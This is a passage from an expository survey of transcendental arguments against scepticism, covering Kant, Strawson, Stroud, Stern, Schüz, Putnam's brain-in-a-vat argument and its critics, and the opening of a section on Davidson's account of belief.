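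The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an alternative explanation by comparing experience to breathing. Once we know how human lungs work, we can tell what the air must be like for people to breathe it, although the lungs don't determine what air is like. Similarly, someone who understood how human experience works might be able to tell what the world must be like, even if the world doesn't depend on our minds at all.

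This helps show how the Refutation could work without Kant's idealism. But the woman may need only an apparent bathtub, whereas lungs need real air. So idealism isn't a premise of the proof, but a defender who rejects it needs another way to argue from an apparent object to a real one.

### Strawson's argument from how things seem

Strawson wanted to keep the core of Kant's position but drop Kant's theory of how the mind constructs experience. His "objectivity argument", in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), begins with self-consciousness instead of time.

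Suppose a man wakes in a dim room and sees a dog on the chair. He looks again and sees that it is his coat. He now thinks that it only *looked* like a dog, so he is thinking about his own experience and distinguishing it from what was on the chair. Strawson argues that self-consciousness depends on being able to make this distinction:

1. A self-conscious being can ascribe different experiences to itself and is conscious that they all belong to one subject.
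2. To think of experiences as its own, it must be able to think of them *as experiences*.
3. To do that, it must have room for a distinction between how things are and how it experiences them as being.
4. Only experience of objects that don't depend on the subject leaves room for this distinction.
5. So there are objects that don't depend on the subject.

The fourth step is easier to accept if one imagines a being that experiences only tickles and flashes of light. It would never have reason to think that something had only seemed to be so, because a tickle that seems to be there is there. An outer object, however, can seem to be something it is not, as when a coat looks like a dog.

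Strawson starts from the distinction between how things seem and how they are, which is hard for a reasoner to reject. Anyone who worries about the evil genius relies on this distinction, because the worry is that everything seems the same although things are quite different.

Strawson had given another argument in *Individuals*. People think of the world as a single system of objects in space and time, and to do this they must be able to identify an object they met before. A woman who leaves her kettle in the kitchen and comes back an hour later can take it to be the same kettle only if she accepts that kettles go on existing when nobody perceives them. A sceptic who asks whether it is *really* the same kettle relies on this way of thinking. But if the sceptic denies that we ever have grounds for identifying a kettle after a gap in observation, there is no single system of objects left in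 which the question makes sense. Strawson charges that the sceptic "quietly rejects one of the conditions" for using the concepts in which the doubt is stated.

This is a serious charge against someone who asks about one kettle and then rejects every possible answer. It is less effective against a reasoner considering the evil genius, who asks whether anything fits the way people think about objects. Someone can understand stories about witches and still doubt whether there are any. Strawson would have to show that the concept of a lasting object is different, because nobody could have it in a world without lasting objects.

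### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud criticised this gap in 1968 while discussing arguments by Strawson and the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. He considered the claim that some proposition must be true for meaningful language to be possible, and answered that the sceptic can always plausibly say it is enough that people *believe* the proposition, or that it looks to them as though it were true.

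The woman with the kettle can talk about "the same kettle" as long as she believes that kettles persist. If the genius destroys her kettle whenever she leaves the kitchen and makes a perfect copy just before she returns, she will go on talking in the same way.

Stroud's objection applies equally to the objectivity argument. The man in the dim room needs to distinguish the coat from how it looked. But if the genius gave him the experience of a dog and then of a coat, he would make the same correction with no coat there. Strawson has shown at most that self-conscious beings must have experience that *presents* independent objects and must believe in them. It doesn't follow that such objects exist. Similarly, Kant has shown at most that the woman in the bath must seem to perceive something lasting outside her.

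In his lectures on Kant, the British philosopher C. D. Broad had similarly suspected that Kant could prove at most that all human beings must believe certain things, or must act as if they did. Robert Stern notes this in *Transcendental Arguments: A Plea for Modesty* (2007).

This weakens the attack on the sceptic's example as well as the proof that there is a world. The attack works only if the evil genius's victim fails to meet some condition for thought. If that condition requires only believing in outer objects and seeming to perceive them, the victim easily meets it.

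In 1994 Stroud explained why he expected other arguments of this kind to fail too. He was willing to accept that thinking in one way may require thinking in another, but he was puzzled about how a fact about the world that implies nothing about anyone's mind could be necessary for people to think as they do. A proof would have to cross "a bridge of necessity" from the mind to the world, which he thought would be a truly remarkable feat.

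Stroud considered two ways to close the gap between how people think of the world and how it is. The first is verificationism, the view that a sentence has meaning only if people can determine whether it is true. On this view, if "this is the same kettle" means something, the woman must have some way of finding out whether it is, so the genius can't keep her in doubt forever. The second is idealism, which denies that the world could differ from how people must think it is or how it appears to them.

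Verificationism and idealism are both controversial. *Stroud's Proposal for Removing the Threat of Skepticism* calls the verification principle on which such arguments typically depend implausible. Stroud's more interesting point is that either view would make the transcendental argument unnecessary. A verificationist can tell the sceptic that "there is a fire in front of me" must be something people can check, without first considering what it takes to know that a pain followed a pleasure. An idealist can likewise say at the outset that there is no hidden reality for the genius to conceal. But a defender who gives up both views cannot get from Kant's five steps, or Strawson's, to a conclusion about the world itself.

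### Whether Stroud draws the line in the right place

Stroud's critics complain that he treats two similar kinds of claim differently. He accepts that one way of thinking can require another, and uses such claims himself, but finds it mysterious that a way of thinking could require something in the world. Stern asks why claims of the first kind should be any easier to establish than claims of the second.

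Stern doesn't think it helps to give the obvious answer, that people know their own minds better than they know the world. The woman in the bath may know without any possibility of error that she is in pain, but she can't learn just by attending to it that *nobody could* put pains and pleasures in order without believing in lasting objects. That is a claim about what is possible, and she has to reason about it in much the same way as she would about a necessary link between thought and the world.

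This seems right as a criticism of Stroud's general pessimism, but a defender of Kant or Strawson still has to explain why an apparent bathtub or an apparent coat would not be enough.

Stern also wants to replace *ambitious* transcendental arguments, which aim to establish how the world is, with *modest* ones, which establish only how things must appear to people or what people must believe. He gives the familiar reason that judgements about what is possible are no safer from the sceptic than perception is.

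Stern considers a possible answer from a 2003 paper by Thomas Grundmann and Catrin Misselhorn, who argued that the sceptic depends on judgements about possibility too. People judge that the evil genius is possible because they can imagine him, not because they perceive that he is, so a sceptic who rejects this kind of judgement can no longer appeal to the genius. Stern objects that the sceptic has no settled position to defend. If judgements about possibility favour the other side, the sceptic can drop them and point out that they might be mistaken. Grundmann and Misselhorn could reply that a mere possibility of error is no reason for doubt, but Stern thinks they would then not need a transcendental argument, since they could have said the same about perception from the start.

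But dropping these judgements weakens the sceptic's case more than Stern allows. Without the genius, the sceptic can only point out that people sometimes make mistakes, which a fallibilist already accepts.

Stern further objects that even if the victim is impossible, the reasoner still needs good grounds for believing that they are not one. If a lifelong brain in a vat could have no beliefs at all, nobody could falsely believe that they are not such a brain. But nobody can falsely believe that two and two make four either, and a person could still believe it for a bad reason and so not know it. Similarly, physical conditions make it impossible to believe falsely that one is alive, but this does not show that anyone has good grounds for the belief. A defender will say that the transcendental argument supplies the grounds the reasoner needs, which brings back the question of how the reasoner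 knows the argument's premises.

Stern would answer the evil genius doubt without a transcendental argument. He thinks he can know his copy of *War and Peace* is in his study without first establishing that nobody has stolen it, unless he has reason to suspect a thief. Similarly, the sceptic has given him no reason to suspect an evil genius. This answer is close to Leite's and will satisfy the same people.

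### What a modest argument can do

Stern still thinks that modest transcendental arguments are useful against a different sceptic, who claims that people don't really perceive objects and have to infer them from something poorer. David Hume reported a common view that bodies appear to the eye as if painted on a flat surface, and that people must judge their distance by reasoning. A sceptic can then ask what justifies the inference from flat patches of colour to solid objects.

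A transcendental argument might show that the experience of self-conscious beings must present them with three-dimensional objects, not just flat patches of colour. If so, the belief in a bathtub doesn't rest on a doubtful inference, because experience presents the bathtub directly. The argument doesn't have to show that the bathtub exists. Stern thinks the sceptic has to meet this argument on its merits. Repeating that people make mistakes isn't enough, because this sceptic claimed that the belief is unjustified even by ordinary standards, which allow for mistakes.

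Stern's conclusion fits well with Pryor's view that seeming to see a hand is reason enough to believe in one. Both have the same limitation, because the genius's victim would also have experience that presents solid bathtubs, and the victim's belief in them would be justified but false.

Another less ambitious argument claims that outer objects are the *best explanation* of people's ability to order their experiences, rather than a strictly necessary condition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions recent proposals to treat transcendental arguments this way. A defender no longer has to cross Stroud's bridge, but has to show that the ordinary world explains more than the genius does, which Vogel and Huemer were already trying to do.

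### Beliefs that nobody can give up

Strawson accepted much of Stroud's criticism, and in a 1985 book he no longer tried to prove that outer objects exist. Following Hume and Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, he held that some beliefs are so deeply rooted in human nature, or so central to human thinking, that no argument can shift them. He concluded that doubts about these beliefs are idle, and that we should point this out instead of trying to refute the doubts. He still saw a use for transcendental arguments, because they reveal which beliefs other ways of thinking depend on.

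Critics object that a doubt may be idle and yet correct. Descartes would have agreed, since he did not take the persistence of his old opinions as evidence that they were true. Strawson can explain why thinking about the genius won't stop a reasoner from believing in the fire, but he can't show that the fire is there.

Stroud tried to draw a slightly stronger conclusion from a modest argument. He began with a puzzle that G. E. Moore had noticed about sentences such as "I believe that it is raining, and it is not raining". Such a sentence could be true, since people have false beliefs about the weather, but nobody can consistently assert it about themselves. Now suppose that nobody can think without believing that there are lasting objects. Then anyone who denied that such objects exist would also have to believe in them. Nobody could find this belief false, in themselves or in someone else,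 without ceasing to think. Stroud called such beliefs invulnerable.

Some philosophers have found this position unstable because it combines the claim that a belief is invulnerable with the admission that it might be untrue. Stroud admitted that such a belief might be untrue, and conceded that invulnerability "might not seem like much reassurance".

If Stroud's argument works, a reasoner could never consistently conclude that there are no lasting objects, which would rule out the most pessimistic results of thinking about the evil genius. But the argument doesn't rule out the conclusion "I do not know whether there are any", because reaching it doesn't require the reasoner to find the belief in lasting objects false.

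### The case for ambitious arguments

Most philosophers who still use transcendental arguments have settled for modest ones. Cheng does so in *Transcendental Epistemology*, where he does not try to answer the evil genius and remains neutral about whether anyone can answer Stroud. He thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to scepticism in discussing these arguments. He also leaves open whether a sceptic could use one, for example by asking what must be true for hallucinations to be possible and concluding that people only ever perceive mental objects.

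Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, defends ambitious transcendental arguments. He points out that Stroud's objection is meant to apply to every argument from thought to the world, including those nobody has invented yet. Stroud therefore needs a general reason for saying that thought only ever requires us to believe certain things about the world, whether or not they are true.

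Schüz finds Stroud's reasons too weak for this. Stroud observes that people can believe something without its being true. But Kant's claim was that only a real lasting object could make the woman's awareness possible, not that the bathtub exists because she believes in it. Stroud can reply that her awareness seems possible without the object, but Kant's defenders will say that this seems impossible to them, and neither side has given the other a reason to change its mind. It also doesn't help to say that the world is independent of human minds. To infer from this that thought never requires any particular fact about the world, Stroud would have to know something general about the world just by reflecting, which is what he finds so puzzling when Kant does it.

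According to Schüz, only a modest transcendental argument can make the objection general. To ascribe beliefs about the world to anyone, people must think of facts as holding whether or not anyone believes them. They must therefore be able to conceive that *all* their beliefs about the world are false.

But one of those beliefs is that there are facts independent of what people believe. Schüz argues that if this belief were false too, the facts would depend on people's beliefs, and some of those beliefs would have to be true. That contradicts the supposition that they are all false. To avoid this, Stroud has to exempt the belief in independent facts from the doubt. Schüz compares it to the standard metre in Paris, which Wittgenstein said we can't say is or isn't a metre long. The belief is part of the standard by which people judge whether anything is true. If Stroud must grant that at least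 one belief of this kind is true, he can't rule out in advance that an ambitious argument might establish others. His objection still holds for ordinary beliefs about what the world happens to contain.

Beliefs might be false even if the facts depended on them. A spiteful spirit, for example, could make everything the opposite of what his victim believed. Schüz could answer that the spirit's own existence would then be a fact that didn't depend on the victim's beliefs.

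Schüz says he is not trying to answer scepticism about the external world. The belief he protects, that some facts are independent of belief, would not help against the genius, because it is also true in the empty void. Whatever the man there believes, it is a fact that he is not sitting by a fire and that the genius is deceiving him. To rule out his situation, a reasoner would need an argument about fires, bodies or vats in particular.

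## Putnam's argument that a lifelong brain in a vat cannot think it is one

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was in one, because its word "vat" would not refer to vats. If he was right, anyone who can suspect that they have always been a brain in a vat has not always been one.

The argument is also meant to escape Stroud's objection that thought may require only a *belief* in external objects. Putnam's condition concerns what words refer to, and believing that there are trees does not make the word "tree" refer to trees.

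### The ant and the causal condition

Putnam begins with an ant crawling across sand. By chance, its track curves and crosses itself until it looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Most people would say, after a little thought, that the ant has not drawn Churchill. It has never seen him or a picture of him, and it did not intend to draw anyone. People can see the line as a picture of Churchill, but the resemblance alone does not make it one. Putnam thinks the same is true of words, including words that run through someone's mind.

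According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam's argument relies on the condition that a word can refer to a thing only if the right kind of causal link connects them. Wright (1992), in *On Putnam's Proof That We Are Not Brains-in-a-Vat*, stresses that this condition is modest. It is enough that English speakers would not be talking about elephants if elephants had played no part in how people use the word "elephant". Causal connections need not settle what every word refers to.

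The connection can also be indirect. Thorpe and Wright, in *Putnam's Proof Revisited*, allow it to run through earlier speakers, so a child who has never left Norway can talk about elephants because other people have encountered them. She can also talk about a kind of thing nobody has encountered, such as a purple elephant with wings, if she can describe it in words that have the right connections.

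The best-known support for the condition is another of Putnam's stories. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a compound called XYZ instead of H<sub>2</sub>O. When a man on Twin Earth asks for "water", most people judge that he is asking for XYZ, even if everything seems the same to him as it does to his double on Earth. A natural explanation is that he has interacted with XYZ but never with H<sub>2</sub>O.

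This judgement doesn't quite settle what to say about a brain in a vat, because the man on Twin Earth has another liquid to talk about, whereas the brain has never encountered anything like a tree. Lengyel and St-Pierre (2012), in *Denial Logic*, quote the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, who holds that when the brain thinks "There's a tree", it means what we mean and is mistaken. Anyone who agrees with Ludwig will reject the causal condition for trees, which Putnam's argument needs as a premise.

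### What a lifelong brain's words could mean

Putnam applies the condition to a universe that has only ever contained brains, their vats and the computer that runs them. None of the brains has seen a tree, talked to anyone who has, or learned other words that could describe one. A brain may seem to see an oak while the words "there is a tree" run through its mind, but no tree caused the experience or the words, even indirectly.

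The brain's word "vat" doesn't refer to the vat it is floating in, even though that vat is real, because the vat doesn't affect how the brain uses the word. The vat keeps the brain alive, much as kidneys keep people alive, but someone who had never learned of kidneys, from experience or from other people, would not refer to them just by making the sound "kidney".

Putnam doesn't settle what the brain's words refer to, but he suggests three possibilities. The brain's sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false under all of them. Anthony Brueckner explains why it is false if the words refer to signals or programs, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

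| What "brain" and "vat" refer to | What would make the sentence true | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Brains and vats as they appear in the brain's experience | The brain has the experience of being a brain in a tank | The computer only ever gives it the experience of having a body |
| The electrical signals that cause those experiences | The brain is one of these signals, suitably related to another | The brain is an organ, not a signal |
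| The features of the program that produce the signals | The brain is one program feature located in another | The brain is an organ, not part of a program |

If the brain's words refer to nothing at all, its sentence has no meaning, and so it isn't true either.

### From a false sentence to a fact about me

Putnam concludes that if we are brains in a vat, our sentence "we are brains in a vat" is false, and that it is therefore "(necessarily) false". He seems to think this shows that we are not brains in a vat, but a brain in a vat would still be in its vat even though its sentence is false.

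So far, then, I can be sure that my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true without being sure what it means. Similarly, suppose a shopper finds a tin labelled "burro" and a friend assures her that the label is accurate. The word means "butter" in Italian and "donkey" in Spanish. Until she learns which language it is in, she knows that the label is true but not what is in the tin.

"Necessarily" is also too strong. As Thorpe and Wright point out, the argument could show at most that we are not *in fact* brains in a vat. There might have been nothing but vats, brains and a computer, and then nobody would have had the concepts to describe the situation.

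In 1986 Brueckner suggested a way to complete the argument. "Vat-English" is the language of a lifelong brain in a vat, and it sounds exactly like English. In the steps below, "brain in a vat" means a lifelong one.

1. Either I am a brain in a vat and speak vat-English, or I am not one and speak English.
2. If I am a brain in a vat, my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is true only if I have the experience of being one.
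3. If I am a brain in a vat, I have no such experience.
4. So if I am a brain in a vat, my sentence is false.
5. If I am not a brain in a vat and speak English, my sentence is true only if I am a brain in a vat.
6. So in that case, too, my sentence is false.
7. So my sentence "I am a brain in a vat" is false.

A lifelong brain in a vat could reach the same conclusion. To get from the truth of my sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" to the fact that I am not one, Brueckner considers adding the premise that the sentence is true if and only if I am not a brain in a vat.

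Philosophers call this step disquotation, because it takes a sentence out of its quotation marks and uses it. Applied to a single word, it lets me say that my word "tree" refers to trees, if it refers to anything. It is hard to see how anyone could say this wrongly about their own language. An Italian and a Spaniard can each say, in their own language, that "burro" refers to burro, and both are right, even though the word means butter in Italian and donkey in Spanish.

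In 1986 Brueckner argued that the extra premise doesn't help, because its meaning depends on who uses it. If I am a lifelong brain in a vat, it leads only to a conclusion in vat-English, perhaps that I am not having the experience of floating in a tank. That conclusion is true, but it doesn't rule out my being a brain in a vat. If the premise has its English meaning, it leads to the conclusion I want. But then I am assuming that I speak English, and by the first step I do so only if I am not a brain in a vat.

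### Why Wright's argument has to be about oneself

Wright gives a version that doesn't divide into two cases or say what the brain's words refer to:

1. My language disquotes.
2. In vat-English, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats.
3. In my language, "brain in a vat" is a meaningful expression.
4. So in my language, "brain in a vat" refers to brains in vats.
5. So my language is not vat-English.
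6. If I am a lifelong brain in a vat, my language, if I have one, is vat-English.
7. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

The causal condition supports the second line, and the fourth follows from the first and third. Wright denies that I must find out which language I speak before I may disquote. I can know that "the Scarlet Pimpernel" names the Scarlet Pimpernel without knowing who he is. Similarly, I can know that "snow" refers to snow in my language even if I only partly know the surroundings that give the word its meaning.

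The shopper's problem is that the label may be in a language she isn't using. Wright shows that his argument fails for the same reason when it is about somebody else. Suppose he is a brain in a vat and you, outside the vat, go through the argument with "Wright" in place of "I". His language disquotes, and "brain in a vat" may mean something in it. But you can't conclude that the phrase refers to brains in vats in his language, because his words may not mean what yours do. This problem doesn't arise when I argue about myself, because I state the argument in the language it is about.

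A common objection is that a brain in a vat could go through the same argument and wrongly convince itself that it was not in a vat. Wright answers that the brain could use the same words, and might even prove something with them, but could not have the same thoughts. The objector may reply that I still can't tell which thoughts I have just had. But to worry about this, I have to think something like "perhaps I have proved only that I don't have the experience of floating in a tank, while I am really in one". Thorpe and Wright point out that a lifelong brain in a vat can't think that it is really in a tank.

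### Whether the proof assumes its conclusion

The British philosopher Bob Hale objected in 2000 that Wright's argument is circular. He accepted that people can use the premises about disquotation whether or not they are in a vat, but he objected to the premise that in vat-English, "brain in a vat" does not refer to brains in vats. Disquotation holds in vat-English too, so a brain that said this about its own language would contradict itself. Only someone outside a vat can state the premise truly, and Hale concluded that using it assumes what Wright wants to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a powerful objection.

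The charge of circularity seems weaker on a closer look. An argument is circular if one has to know the conclusion first in order to know a premise, not just if the premise would be false if the conclusion were. People accept Hale's disputed premise because of cases like the ant and Twin Earth, not because they have checked that they aren't in a vat. Hale also needs the brain's term "vat-English" to name the language the brain speaks. That term contains the word "vat", which has a different meaning for the brain, so the brain's version of the premise might be true.

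Brueckner later withdrew some of his own criticism. By 2003 he held that knowing one's words disquote (that one's word "tree" refers to trees, for example) is just part of understanding one's own language, "whatever it is and whatever I am". He then considered a shorter argument: If I am a lifelong brain in a vat, my word "tree" does not refer to trees. My word "tree" does refer to trees. So I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

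He thought the second premise assumed too much, because it could be true only if there were trees. He therefore weakened it to "if my word 'tree' refers, it refers to trees" and adjusted the other premise to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason to doubt that this helps. Many philosophers think that a word like "tree" only serves to pick out a real kind of thing. If there is no such kind, the word "trees" in the weakened premise has no meaning, so the premise isn't true.

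Thorpe and Wright ask whether the argument could convince someone who starts with an open mind about being in a vat. Some valid arguments with good premises can't convince a person who is undecided about the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that it looks as though the rain has stopped, so it has stopped, so on this occasion appearance and reality agree. A bright sky is normally an excellent reason to think that the rain has stopped. But someone who seriously wondered whether their eyes were deceiving them couldn't rely on how the sky looks, so the argument couldn't settle their doubt.

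Whether Putnam's proof has the same fault depends on whether a lifelong brain in a vat would have any thoughts. If it would have none, then in wondering whether I am such a brain, I am wondering whether my words mean anything, and I can no longer assume that "brain in a vat" is meaningful in my language. If the vat only changes what the brain's thoughts are about, I can still assume that my words mean something and that I can disquote them.

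On this milder assumption, Thorpe and Wright reach the verdict "Charge Not Proven", a Scottish form of acquittal that stops short of "not guilty". They are cautious because they have found no positive evidence that I can refer to brains in vats, only that the sceptic doesn't challenge my ability to do so. This is awkward for anyone who wants to combine Putnam's proof with the transcendental reply, which says that the victim has no thoughts about the world, because the proof gets harder for an open-minded reasoner to use the more thought a vat would destroy.

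### What the sceptic has already granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tries to avoid the charge of circularity by taking a premise from the sceptic. The closure argument begins by saying that you know that having a body rules out being a brain in a vat. The encyclopedia continues from there:

1. You know that having a body rules out being a brain in a vat.
2. So you have the concept of a brain in a vat.
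3. No lifelong brain in a vat has that concept.
4. So you are not a lifelong brain in a vat.

Once you have deduced this, according to the encyclopedia, you *know* that you are not such a brain. But one premise of the closure argument is that you don't know this. So if the argument's opening premise is true, that premise is false. You don't have to claim that the opening premise is true, because you are only working out what follows from something the sceptic said.

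The argument has a gap near the end. If the sceptic's opening premise is true, it follows that you are not a lifelong brain in a vat. But to *know* this by deducing it, you must know that the premise is true, not just suppose it for the sake of argument, and the premise is itself a claim about what you know. The sceptic can therefore say that you may have the concept of a brain in a vat but don't know that you do.

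But a sceptic can't comfortably say that after asking you to accept the premise. Thorpe and Wright argue that if the sceptic allows that you can refer to brains in vats, you can use this in Putnam's argument. If the sceptic doesn't allow it, you aren't entitled to assume that you understand the story, so you have no reason to worry about it. The underdetermination argument also asks you to consider the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat, so a sceptic who uses it faces the same choice.

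A sceptic who only borrows other people's premises, as Sextus did, can leave them to resolve the conflict. They could give up the causal condition, which is part of a philosophical theory and much less obvious than the fact that bodiless brains don't have bodies. So the argument is effective for people already confident of the causal condition, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it.

### A mind deceived by a spirit

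Descartes' evil genius deceives a mind in a world with no physical things, and Putnam's argument seems to apply to that mind too. Wright describes a kind of hypothesis that, if true, nobody could express in any language, because its truth would change what the words mean. He thinks the evil genius hypothesis is presumably of this kind.

This may not be quite right. A bodiless victim has a mind and is in constant contact with another mind, so it might well have words for minds, wishes and deceit. It could perhaps think, correctly, that somebody is deceiving it. But Wright also shows that the argument works against any hypothesis that would change the meaning of even one of my words. My word "fire" refers to fires, but it would not refer to them in the language of a mind that had never had even indirect contact with fires. So I am not that mind.

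A sceptic could suppose that the genius learned about fires in some earlier world and passed the idea on to his victim. Putnam had to leave the scientist out of his story because the scientist could have passed on ideas in the same way. But if the genius has never known a physical world and the causal condition applies to him, he has no idea of fire either, and it is unclear how he could set out to deceive anyone about fires.

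The argument also applies to the being created a moment ago, even if it is standing in front of a real kettle, because it hasn't had time to learn what a brain or a vat is. But the argument does little to protect arithmetic from doubt. Numbers don't cause anything, so number words probably don't need a causal connection to numbers in order to refer to them, and the genius could still make Descartes go wrong whenever he adds two and three.

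### The victim captured last night

Putnam's argument does not apply to someone whose brain a surgeon put in a vat last night, because that person's words still mean what they meant before the operation. Wright, Peter Smith and several others therefore concluded that a sceptic need only suppose that the brain was removed recently. For this reason, David Christensen called Putnam's argument "little more than a philosophical curiosity" in 1993.

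Switching from a lifelong vat to an operation last night narrows the sceptic's argument. In Putnam's universe, nearly everything I believe about the physical world would be false, so the sceptic can use the closure argument against all of those beliefs at once. If I was put in the vat only last night, very few of them would be false. Wright suggests that the sceptic add that the scientist, after putting me in the vat, accidentally destroys himself and the rest of the material universe. Then most of my beliefs about the present would be false, though my beliefs about the past would still be largely true.

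Thorpe (2018), in *Closure Scepticism and The Vat Argument*, argues that these surviving beliefs are enough to defeat the sceptic. He begins with an everyday example in which he looks out of the window and then back at his laptop. The laptop might have vanished in the meantime, and the evening light reflecting off his glass table might have created a perfect image of it. His experience would be the same, but he is justified in believing this hasn't happened because he knows how improbable such a reflection is.

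He deals with a recent capture in the same way. Suppose the sceptic says scientists put me in a vat a year ago and everything else was then destroyed. This story doesn't threaten my beliefs about the world before then. I believe that a year ago nobody was close to keeping a brain alive in a vat, and that nobody had any reason to do it to me. I can use these beliefs to reject the story.

The sceptic might attack my older beliefs with a second story, in which I was in a vat until a year ago, when somebody gave me a body in a world just like the one I believe in. That would make my beliefs about the more distant past false, but not those about the past year. But I have seen nothing this year, such as old vat machinery, that suggests anyone ever had such technology.

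The sceptic cannot combine the two stories either. I would then have been in a vat until a year ago, in a body for a moment, and in a vat ever since. That would threaten all my beliefs about the world at once, but I would not have had time to learn what a brain is, so Putnam's argument would apply again. Thorpe concludes that neither kind of story works for the sceptic, because I can use my beliefs against a story that leaves many of them alone, and I would lack the concepts to understand a story that threatens nearly all of them.

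This argument works only against a sceptic who lets me keep my ordinary beliefs until there is a good argument against them. Thorpe sets aside the sceptic who demands that I first prove them from premises that don't depend on experience. He also assumes that a belief is justified only if the evidence makes it more likely than not, and admits that the argument may not succeed by a stricter standard.

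Genia Schönbaumsfeld draws a similar distinction in *Epistemic Angst Intellectual Courage and Radical Scepticism*. She calls the case of a person recently put in a vat a *local* scenario, because it casts doubt on some of what the person perceives but assumes a world with vats, brains and scientists. A lifelong vat is a *global* scenario, which casts doubt on whether the person has ever perceived anything outside their own mind. A world containing only the victim and the vat is more radical still. She groups Descartes' demon with the lifelong vat if he really exists and causes the experiences, and with the more radical case if he is only a way of picturing a mind alone with its impressions.

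Schönbaumsfeld argues that local doubts don't add up to a global one. A square tower looks round from far away, and I discover the mistake by walking up to it and looking again. If I could trust neither look, I couldn't tell that I had seen the same tower twice, so I would have no evidence that my eyes had ever misled me. In her view, the case of someone recently captured and put in a vat shows only what the tower shows, that people can make mistakes.

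Thorpe claims that I can rule out having recently been captured, while Schönbaumsfeld claims that even if I couldn't, that possibility wouldn't support a doubt about everything. Her claim is safer, but it is less help to someone who wants to know whether the fire in front of them is real.

### Captures further back

A sceptic might suppose that a person was put in a vat so long ago that they have no useful beliefs from before it happened. Thorpe replies that by the time he learned what a brain was, he already had many beliefs about the world, and nothing in the world suggested that anyone could put people in vats. If he had been captured earlier, he would not yet have had the concept of a brain, so Putnam's argument would apply again.

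But a victim might instead have had the concept and slowly lost it. Wright gives the example of a man who is afraid that someone will secretly move him to an exact duplicate of Earth. After ten years there, his word "Edinburgh" would refer to the duplicate city, and his words for the two planets would have changed their meanings too. He could then use an argument just like Wright's to prove that the sentence "I have not spent the last ten years on Twin Earth" was true. The proof would be no comfort, because he would still have been moved.

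The same could happen to a woman captured at twenty who is now seventy, if her word "vat" has gradually come to refer to part of the computer's program. Putnam's argument would prove that her sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but it would no longer deny what she feared at twenty. So Putnam's argument can take over from Thorpe's only if the victim *never* had the concept.

Thorpe and Wright later described a case that is harder for Thorpe's reply. In it, scientists captured me a few years ago, after a normal education and recently enough that my words still have their old meanings. Since then, they have given me every belief I have that suggests such a capture is impossible, either directly or through invented experiences of learning. I can understand this story, and I can't use those beliefs against it. Thorpe and Wright do not decide whether it succeeds. If it does, I may not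 know that there is a fire in front of me, but the sceptic would have given up the doubt about whether there was ever a world, because the victim in the story did once live among fires.

### A situation that nobody in it could describe

A sceptic could leave out brains and vats and say only that my experiences are as they are now but all my beliefs about the world are false. Someone like that would still have experiences and beliefs, and so could presumably think about them. The causal condition therefore doesn't stop me from understanding the sceptic's suggestion.

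Thorpe and Wright answer with a murder case. The evidence points to Jon. One detective says only that perhaps Jon didn't do it. Another points out that Jon has an identical twin who could have taken the knife, had as much to gain and wanted to incriminate his brother. Only the second detective gives the inspector a reason to keep the case open, because she has offered another explanation of the evidence. The bare suggestion that all my beliefs are false is like the first detective's remark, because it doesn't explain why I have the experiences I do. Once the sceptic supplies a cause, such as a computer, we can ask again who could understand the story.

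Wright thinks one worry survives Putnam's argument. From outside, we can see that a lifelong brain in a vat lacks the concepts to grasp the most important facts about its own situation. Perhaps we also lack the concepts to grasp some important truth about ours. Putnam's method can refute any such story that we understand, but it can't rule out one that we are unable to understand.

The worry matters to Putnam because his main target was metaphysical realism, not scepticism. Metaphysical realism is roughly the view that the world is as it is independently of how people think about it, and Putnam took it to imply that even the best possible theory might be wrong. He used the vat as a model of how that could happen. He replied to Wright that nobody could describe the hidden situation, even in outline, without words such as "cause" and "space", whose meanings would change if the description were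 true. Thorpe and Wright suggest a description that may avoid this problem, namely that there are facts we cannot represent in thought, and that they would matter enormously to us if we could know them.

If there were facts we could never understand, we would be ignorant of them but not wrong about them, because we would have no beliefs about them. Descartes could still be sitting beside his fire and know that he was.

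## Davidson, McDowell and Brandom on what a mind needs in order to have beliefs

Putnam denied that a lifelong brain in a vat could think that it was in a vat, but he left open what else it might think. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) asked what any creature needs in order to have beliefs at all. John McDowell and Robert Brandom, both of the University of Pittsburgh, gave their own answers. On each of these accounts, some of the genius's victims have no beliefs, so the genius can't have given them false ones. The accounts differ on which victims lack beliefs, and Davidson also argued that if a creature has beliefs, most of them must be true.

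### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson approached belief through the problem of understanding a stranger. In an example he took from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, a linguist visits a man whose language no outsider has learned. The man accepts the sentence "Gavagai" when a rabbit runs past and rejects it when there is no rabbit. The linguist knows neither what the sentence means nor what the man believes. Knowing either would help her work out the other, but she has to discover both at once.

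She can do this only by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. She takes "Gavagai" to be about whatever regularly causes him to accept it, namely rabbits. If he might be wrong about everything, she could translate his words however she liked. Once she has a translation that works, she can catch him in mistakes, such as saying "Gavagai" about a brown hat at dusk.

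Davidson held that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about a person's beliefs. He concluded that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever normally causes it. A creature therefore has beliefs only if something regularly causes its responses, so that an interpreter could match the responses to their causes. Davidson thought it also follows that most of anyone's beliefs are true, though any one of them may be false.

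On this account, a lifelong brain in a vat is not massively deceived. If one state of the computer always makes the brain accept "there is a fire", then the brain's belief is about that state and is usually true. If nothing regularly causes the brain's experiences, its thoughts are about nothing, so it cannot be mistaken. The same reasoning applies to a bodiless mind whose experiences come from the genius's decisions.

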